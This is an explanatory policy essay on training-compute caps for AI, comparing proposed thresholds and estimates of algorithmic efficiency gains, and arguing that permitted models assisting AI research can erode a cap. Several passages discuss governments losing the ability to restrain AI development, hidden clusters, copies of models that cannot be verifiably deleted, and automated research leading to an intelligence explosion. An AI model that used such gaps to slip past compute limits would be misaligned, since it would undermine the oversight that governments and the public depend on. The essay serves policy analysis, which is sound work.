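# How AI-assisted research under a training-compute cap can weaken the cap

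## What a training-compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A training-compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers and campaigners who want to halt or slow the development of more capable AI have proposed several such caps, usually as part of an international agreement. The most capable models have so far needed enormous amounts of computation, which only large collections of specialised chips can supply, and inspectors can find and count chips. But a model's capability also depends on the methods used to train it, which the cap does not restrict. Researchers keep improving these methods, increasingly with the help of AI models that the cap allows, and better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

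### Training runs and how to count them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters step by step so that the model's outputs improve, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. After training, anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model, which is called inference.

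Every adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the training compute of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes. This total is different from the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second. An article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Most caps limit the total, and some proposals also limit the speed.

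There are two common ways to estimate a training run's total compute. One is to multiply the speed of a chip by the number of chips and the running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week at full speed, and twice as many at half speed, which is closer to what real runs achieve. The other way is to calculate the total from the model's design and training data. For the standard language-model architecture, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, and its developer knows both figures before the run begins.

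There is less agreement on which computation should count toward the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, without the test runs before it or the post-training after it. The EU's AI Act counts all the computation used to raise a model's capabilities before release, including the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) typically added only about 1 percent to the compute used. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Leaving out those improvements may be acceptable in a threshold for reporting, but a ban that left them out would still allow large gains in capability.

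*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft of a ban. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Chips can work with more or less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This prevents a developer from reducing the total by switching formats.

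### Why the proposals limit operations and not capability

Proponents of a cap worry about what a model can do, but capability is harder than compute to limit in advance. A developer can state the number of operations in a planned run, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained and tested. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error fairly smoothly, but practical skills can appear abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

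Evaluations of dangerous capabilities also cannot account for failure modes that nobody has thought of, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. And if a test does reveal a dangerous model, that model already exists. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures.

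An outsider can also check the number of operations. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning their trade secrets. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants prohibitions to have definitions "as crisp as possible", and contrasts software, which anyone can copy and send across a border, with AI chips, which are scarce and very hard to make. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite, is an arms-control precedent for a crisp number. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons.

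These are good arguments for counting operations, but they support a filter better than a ban. Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for compute thresholds, call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Missing a dangerous model is worse under a ban, which leaves the training run legal, than under a filter, where the regulator loses an early warning. Thresholds do miss cases. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

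### The caps proposed so far

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that give a figure for the cap: those of Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2025). The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest.

| Proposal | Bans runs above | Licence or monitoring above | How real models compare with the ban |
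|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) exceed it |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below it |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Most Claude models of 2026 (under 10²⁶) fall below it |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Most Claude models of 2026 (under 10²⁶) fall below it |

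DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI, are 2025 models whose parameters anyone can download. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes post-training. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases with at least a factor of ten to spare, while a cap of 10²⁴ would have ruled out even the two open models from 2025.

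Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but its wording sounds like a reporting rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling and say that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". They probably did intend a ban, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers and the earlier one is meant to prevent runs beyond a threshold.

The difference matters because the thresholds that governments have adopted mostly trigger extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory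 trigger from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish thinks could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Aguirre's plan, by contrast, would require a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as the EU's.

Some proposals ban training runs above a threshold and supervise those in a range below it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the run's total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only training techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

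Limits on hardware back up the limits on total training compute. Scher and colleagues would allow no cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would pass 10²² in just over a week. Aguirre would ban clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and a cluster at that limit could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at a tenth of that speed, so the same run would take just over three years.

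### What a limit on each run leaves free

A cap applies to one run at a time. Taken by itself, it does not restrict any of the following:

- inference on models that already exist
- any number of training runs below the limit
- experiments with new training methods
- research on those methods, whether people or AI systems do it

Of the activities a training cap leaves free, inference has the widest consequences. A single request to a model takes far less computing than training did, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can add up to more than the training run. Scher and colleagues leave inference on existing models unrestricted because they want people to keep the benefits of present AI. If governments adopted a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, companies could keep using existing models trained with many times that amount, unless the agreement also withdrew them. Scher and colleagues write that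 once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training, and that their proposed framework concentrates on training.

The cap limits neither the number nor the kind of smaller runs. The computing needed for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a hundred runs of 10²⁴, or ten thousand of 10²². A developer can use many small runs to learn which training methods work best, which is the main purpose of experiments, but cannot simply combine their results to get the larger model.

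Experiments already use a lot of computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing in which capabilities research and development takes 64 percent and serving customers takes 19 percent. A cap on individual training runs restricts that 64 percent only when a single run exceeds the cap. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share itself, for instance to 15 percent, which would also constrain experiments too small for a per-run cap to affect.

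Research into better training methods does not need a large training run. A person can think of a better method at a desk, and an AI system can propose one, write the code for it and analyse the results, all through inference. Under partial automation, AI systems do some AI research tasks and people are still needed for the rest. Under full automation, AI systems do all of them, so the research could continue without human researchers. Neither breaks a rule that limits only the operations in a training run, which is why Scher and colleagues add separate restrictions on research.

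### Raw compute and effective compute

Three quantities describe what better methods do to a cap. Raw compute is the number of operations a run actually performs, whatever the quality of the method. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little raw compute a method needs to reach a given capability, compared with a reference method: if the reference needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a new method needs 10²⁴, the new method is ten times as efficient. Effective compute is the product of the two,

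effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic efficiency,

and it equals the number of operations the reference method would have needed for the same result. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at tenfold efficiency thus amounts to 10²⁵ effective FLOP. An inspector who enforces a cap of 10²⁴ would count 10²⁴ operations and let it pass, although the model is as capable as one that the old method could have produced only by breaking the cap ten times over.

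In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov gives an example with current models. If Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods new in 2026 triple the effective compute of a training run, then a developer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but the same calculation works with other numbers.

Effective compute is harder to define than this suggests. Someone has to choose the reference method and decide what counts as the same capability, and two reasonable choices can give different answers. Efficiency can also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model at each step: the gain might be 1.1-fold in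 a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute does, but they consider it much harder to measure, and a regulator needs a number that is available early and cheaply. They also don't count efficiency gains as a way of circumventing a threshold, because they see them as gradual improvements in technique that the field would make anyway. That distinction is reassuring for a reporting rule but does little for a cap, since the permitted models become more capable whether or not anyone set out to evade it.

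## The argument that permitted models weaken the cap

Effective compute can grow while raw compute stands still, and the researchers who make it grow now have AI models to help them. The argument that this help undermines a cap has five premises:

1. Models that the cap allows, whether they date from before it or after it, do part of AI research.
2. Their work speeds up the discovery of more efficient training methods.
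3. Those methods work in runs that stay under the cap.
4. The gains grow large enough to bring the capability that the cap was meant to prevent under the limit.
5. The authorities do not adjust the rules in time.

If all five hold, a developer can legally train the very model that the cap exists to prevent.

The fourth premise depends on a ratio. Suppose the cap is C FLOP, and the forbidden capability takes K FLOP with the methods known when the cap comes into force. A legal run can reach the capability once algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of K/C. If K is 10²⁶ and C is 10²⁴, methods have to become 100 times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, this will take a little over four years. Any steady gain will eventually be enough, unless the capability has some minimum requirement that no method can reduce. Governments therefore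 have time to act, but they cannot tell how much, because nobody knows K.

This argument predates the current proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observed that improving algorithms is intellectual work, which AI may automate early, and that the compute needed for a given capability could then fall quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that growth in physical computing will run into limits within a decade, while AI models could start to accelerate progress in algorithms, data and post-training. A cap would legally limit training runs sooner, but it would not restrict this acceleration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the falling compute requirement the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

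The premises about discovery and about small runs are the most open to doubt. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. And some methods help only in very large runs, which a cap forbids.

Whether the rules adjust in time depends as much on politics as on measurement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The United States and China can each veto that approval, so either government could restore the old cap.

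### The strongest permitted model is a research assistant

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI progress before any system can automate AI research. But a model just short of automating AI research is already a very good research assistant, and its users can use it to help close the remaining gap. A cap meant to prevent models that help make biological weapons would not have this problem to the same degree.

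In a post on the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the main goal as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. This goal, though sensible for most technologies, pushes the cap up towards the level at which the permitted models are most useful for research. In the example above, raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would cut the necessary gain from a hundredfold to tenfold, and the time needed to achieve it from about four years to two at the same rate of progress. The time would probably fall further, because developers could train better assistants under the higher cap and progress would speed up.

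MIRI recommends a cap well below the best existing models, because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train an automated AI researcher. A low cap widens the gap that research has to close. It also weakens the AI assistants, but only those trained after it takes effect.

A government could instead regulate the assistants directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, includes a limit on which models may help with AI research. The strictest version allows none. The preferred version allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so that companies would do their research with older and weaker systems than the ones they sell. Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Such a limit would let a government permit stronger models for other uses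 than for AI research, which a training cap alone cannot do.

### Two harms from falling compute requirements

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It assumes a regime like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which Barnett co-wrote. He writes that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. More efficient methods undermine both conditions, causing two separate harms.

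AI-assisted research can weaken the cap in two ways. It can make a dangerous model trainable in a permitted run on a monitored cluster. Inspectors can still see that run, so the government can respond by lowering the threshold. It can also make the same model trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the threshold then helps little, because the authorities cannot see who exceeds it.

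The draft's own figures suggest that the harm in monitored clusters would come first. A model that takes the full 10²⁴ FLOP is legal to train in a large data centre, but training it on the largest unmonitored cluster, which has 16 chips, would take an impractical two years. That time would fall to 73 days if methods improved tenfold, and to about a week if they improved a hundredfold.

Barnett thinks governance through compute would probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task), and wants a plan that does not depend on preventing such runs. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and would not want governments to do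 so.

### Why Barnett would restrain weaker systems too

A system that cannot cause a catastrophe itself may help to build one that can. Barnett therefore uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to cover systems that could cause catastrophic harm directly, systems that could substantially help to develop such systems, and systems that someone could modify to do either.

Barnett's main reason for including research assistants is that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster of a few chips to run. If the finished model can automate AI research, it can drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, and a government would have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run it. If the government deleted the model instead, no method exists for proving to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already leaves many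 copies on many chips, and the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett also expects strong incentives to build such models, since automating research looks less dangerous than, for example, designing weapons.

This reasoning challenges Barnett's own plan, which permits inference on existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Under his definition, a model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it can "substantially" aid the development of a harmful one, and he concedes that nobody knows how to measure when a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development on its own. The more the permitted models contribute to research, the harder it becomes to justify leaving their use unrestricted.

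Barnett also rates how reversible each development is, and he puts continued algorithmic progress in the worst class, "almost impossible". He gives no separate argument for this rating, but a simple one is that a training method can fit in a short paper or in one researcher's memory, which makes it even harder to take back than a terabyte of model parameters. He rates the problem of untracked chips as only "difficult" to reverse, and chips are physical objects that a determined government might still find. A research ban imposed after a year of rapid progress would stop further weakening of the cap but would not undo that year's weakening. The government could compensate by lowering the cap, as long as the relevant clusters were still large enough to monitor.

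Barnett's chart of how these developments affect one another also contains a loop, although the paper does not single it out. Algorithmic progress can lead to catastrophically dangerous models, a category that includes automated researchers. Such models make any failure of research restrictions worse, because those restrictions work by tracking people. Failed restrictions, in turn, lead to more algorithmic progress.

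### How this differs from other ways a cap can fail

People were improving training methods long before AI systems could help them, so a cap would weaken even without that help. Human researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress in one step. Permitted models weaken the cap only to the extent that they speed up discovery. Suppose people alone would triple efficiency every year, and people with AI assistants would raise it ninefold. A hundredfold margin would then last about two years instead of four, and keeping the assistants out of research could win back only those two years.

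Cheating is a different problem, because it breaks the rule. A developer might hide a cluster, understate the size of a run or spread it over several sites that inspectors do not visit. Better inspection helps against all of these, but not against an honest developer with a better method. The two problems make each other worse. Efficient methods let a cheater manage with fewer chips, and a government that abandons the agreement can immediately use whatever methods have accumulated under it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes this overhang for a similar deal.

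Developers can also legally get more capability out of a capped run without discovering anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions three ways: letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, fine-tuning it, and distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. These also weaken a cap, and distillation uses a permitted model to do so. But they rely on existing abilities and techniques, so they would continue even if all research stopped. They therefore fall outside the argument in the five premises, which concerns new methods.

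The argument also does not require an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating by itself. Assistants that made research 20 percent faster, and never got any better at it, would still shorten the time a cap stays effective. An explosion would occur only if each improvement in the models sped up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even with a fixed supply of compute.

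Even fully automated research might stall under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. The paper adds that researchers under a lasting limit might turn to methods that make better use of small runs. Such methods could slowly weaken the cap until someone can legally train a model with capabilities it was meant to prevent. If the first such model is an automated AI researcher, an intelligence explosion could follow.

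### Three test cases

If governments halted all work on training methods, whether by people or AI systems, nobody would discover more efficient methods (premise 2), and the models would have no such research to do. The cap would then keep limiting models to about the same level of capability. MIRI points out that the statistical laws relating compute to a model's average error assume fixed algorithms and data, so forecasts of what a given number of operations can produce would become much more reliable. The cap could still be too high from the start. MIRI calls its own figure a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. Because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, it also accepts the gamble that no method from secret, illicit research will make that amount enough.

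**A cap with human researchers only.** If a government lets people continue their research but bars AI systems from it, the premise that permitted models do part of the work (premise 1) fails. But a method works just as well in a capped run if a person finds it, so the cap still weakens at the speed of human research, which may be too fast for the cap to serve its purpose. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barring AI systems from research would also be hard to implement, because programmers use AI models for ordinary coding, and someone has to decide when that becomes AI research.

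Capping new training while leaving stronger old models in use removes no premise of the argument. It strengthens the first premise, because the best research assistants would then be models that nobody could legally train again. Even a ban on all new training would leave these models in use, although their discoveries could not legally be used in a training run. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their proposed cap in mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so a ban on using them would not be feasible. They thought continued use was acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. An agreement that began at the end of 2026 would leave far more capable assistants in use.

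The draft adds two protections to the cap. To counter premise 2, it bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. To counter premise 3, it uses a list of approved techniques to keep new methods out of the larger permitted runs. A government that adopted only the cap would have neither protection.

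## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

How long a cap holds depends largely on how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises, and researchers disagree widely about that. Barnett cites historical estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If reaching a given capability takes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, three years of threefold annual gains would cut that to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would still require a large data centre. Three years of sixtyfold annual gains would cut it to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than a week.

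Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring efficiency in different ways. Some fit formulas to many models at once, some compare models by test scores, and some repeat an old result and measure how much less compute it now takes.

### Fitting scaling laws to many models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens T. A common form is

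L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Tᵇ.

E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to real models. To measure progress in methods, they also include the date, so that a parameter or a token can count for more in later years. They then calculate how much compute the better methods saved from the growth in that weight.

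Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took this approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of test text. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three. Their 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. This interval is wider than the whole range that Barnett cites.

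The interval is so wide partly because developers were building larger models while improving their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Loss on a fixed body of text is also a narrow measure of capability, because it leaves out everything a model learns in post-training. The data end before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering.

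### Comparing benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure something closer to what a cap is meant to prevent. But the best models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a few years, or even months, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by linking many benchmarks. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B link all three. A statistical model then places every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, without assuming anything about how capability grows with time or compute.

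Researchers can use estimates of each model's training compute to compare how much compute it took to reach the same score in different years. The amount needed fell by a factor of about six each year. This figure includes gains from post-training, because the models are tested after post-training.

Such estimates are pushed up when developers tune their later models to do well on popular benchmarks and when test questions leak into training data, because a small recent model may then look more capable than it is. Errors in compute figures could push the estimates down. Outsiders have to guess how much compute went into most commercial models, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate compute by a larger factor for the newest models than for older ones, they will miss part of the efficiency gain, but overestimating it by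 the same factor for all models doesn't change the yearly rate.

The highest estimates in Barnett's range also rely on test scores. They measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score that another developer has already reached. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, because the later developer can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's outputs. Under a cap, developers could still catch up with existing strong models this way. But they would have nobody to copy for a capability that no model yet had, so a sixtyfold rate is probably too high to assume when assessing a cap meant to keep such a capability from ever appearing.

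### Reproducing an old result

The simplest method is to pick an old model and see how quickly people can now train an equally good one. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold rate from scaling laws.

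Everyone aims at the same target here, so there is no need to compare unlike models. But the results measure training time, and making better use of a chip or switching to a faster one shortens a run without removing any operations, so neither helps a developer stay under a cap counted in FLOP. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the paper points out that a fuller measure would include practical capabilities and the effect of scale.

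Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more controlled version. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select useful text. Patel and Han could not compare losses fairly because the training data differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

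Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them approximates the total gain, which is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A cap on FLOP limits the size of a training run regardless of the quality of its data.

Patel and Han doubt that their results carry over to the largest models. A small model has little room to store what it learns and gains a lot from clean data, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was making very large runs possible, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot show. The lowest proposed cap is 100,000 times that size. They used only public recipes and data, so their results leave out anything the leading companies kept secret.

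### Why the estimates disagree

AI companies can measure efficiency better than outsiders because they know how much compute their own models used. Davidson guesses at their method and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it records a gain of about threefold. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from calculations like this. These estimates may be too high for a world with a cap, because some methods save more compute on larger runs.

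| Method | Source | Period | Yearly gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3x (1.5x to 64x) | Model size and methods improved together |
| Benchmark scores | Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | about 6x | Tuning to tests; guessed training compute |
| Time to match GPT-2's loss | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 2019–2026 | about 2.5x | Small model; counts time, not operations |
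| Retraining old recipes | Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | about 1.9x | Very small runs; public methods only |
| Companies' own comparisons | Davidson | recent | 10x (rumoured) | Training runs grew in the meantime |

The lower figures cover only pretraining, and the two lowest come from small models. The sixfold figure covers all of training, including post-training. If pretraining methods improved threefold a year and better post-training doubled that gain, the total would be sixfold, and the two estimates by Ho's groups would not conflict. That split is only an illustration, but we would expect a gap like this when one study measures one stage of training and the other measures all of it.

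*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, also suggests that post-training matters a lot. It reports that the best score on an index built by the Rosetta Stone method has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so anyone who tracked only pretraining would have missed much of the progress. The figure does not mean that efficiency grew 90 percent faster, because the index measures capability, which also rises with added compute.

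The benchmark method is the most useful for a cap, because a government cares what a finished model can do, not which stage of training produced the ability. A sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed therefore seems a better working figure than a threefold one, though it depends on guesses about other people's training runs.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

All of these estimates cover several past years. The pace may have changed in 2026, and the main evidence for that comes from OpenAI. On November 22, its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards.

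The figures are log-perplexities. To calculate one, researchers look up the probability the model assigned to each token in a test text, given the text before it, such as the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

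In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026, and left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

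Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If loss follows L = E + k/Cᵃ, where C is effective compute and E, k and a are constants, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, then loss falls each year by roughly a × (L − E) × ln g. As L gets closer to E, the same growth in effective compute reduces loss by less. For loss to fall seven times as fast, ln g would have to become at least seven times as large.

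Taken literally, that gives strange results. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had grown threefold a year before 2026, it would have grown more than 2,000-fold a year since. If it had grown only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold a year, which is fast but conceivable, especially because effective compute includes larger training runs as well as better methods. So either OpenAI's pretraining had made little progress before the break, or the same formula does not hold before and after it.

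Progress had probably been slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and reasoning, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and solved the problem around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company then had two years of ordinary human research to apply and plenty of unused compute for larger runs. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and faults METR's report for leaving it out.

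Mowshowitz quotes a post by Tenobrus, whom he identifies with METR, saying that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The loss record doesn't show how large that part is. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP, and without that chart nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

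The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change, though a change in 2024 would not explain a break in 2026. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The test text is code, so a company could lower its models' loss by training them on more code.

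If gw is right, the fairest figure is an average over the whole record. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the early rate and well under half the recent one. A government that had set a cap in 2025 based on the nearly flat years would still have been surprised, because research had continued while little of it appeared in published models, and the gains then arrived within months.

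### Which caps would have allowed the Claude models of 2026

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some record-setting ones, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which shows what efficient methods can already do. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

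The caps of 10²⁷ FLOP proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would never have put these models' capabilities out of reach. Both plans also require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that requirement might still have applied to many of the models.

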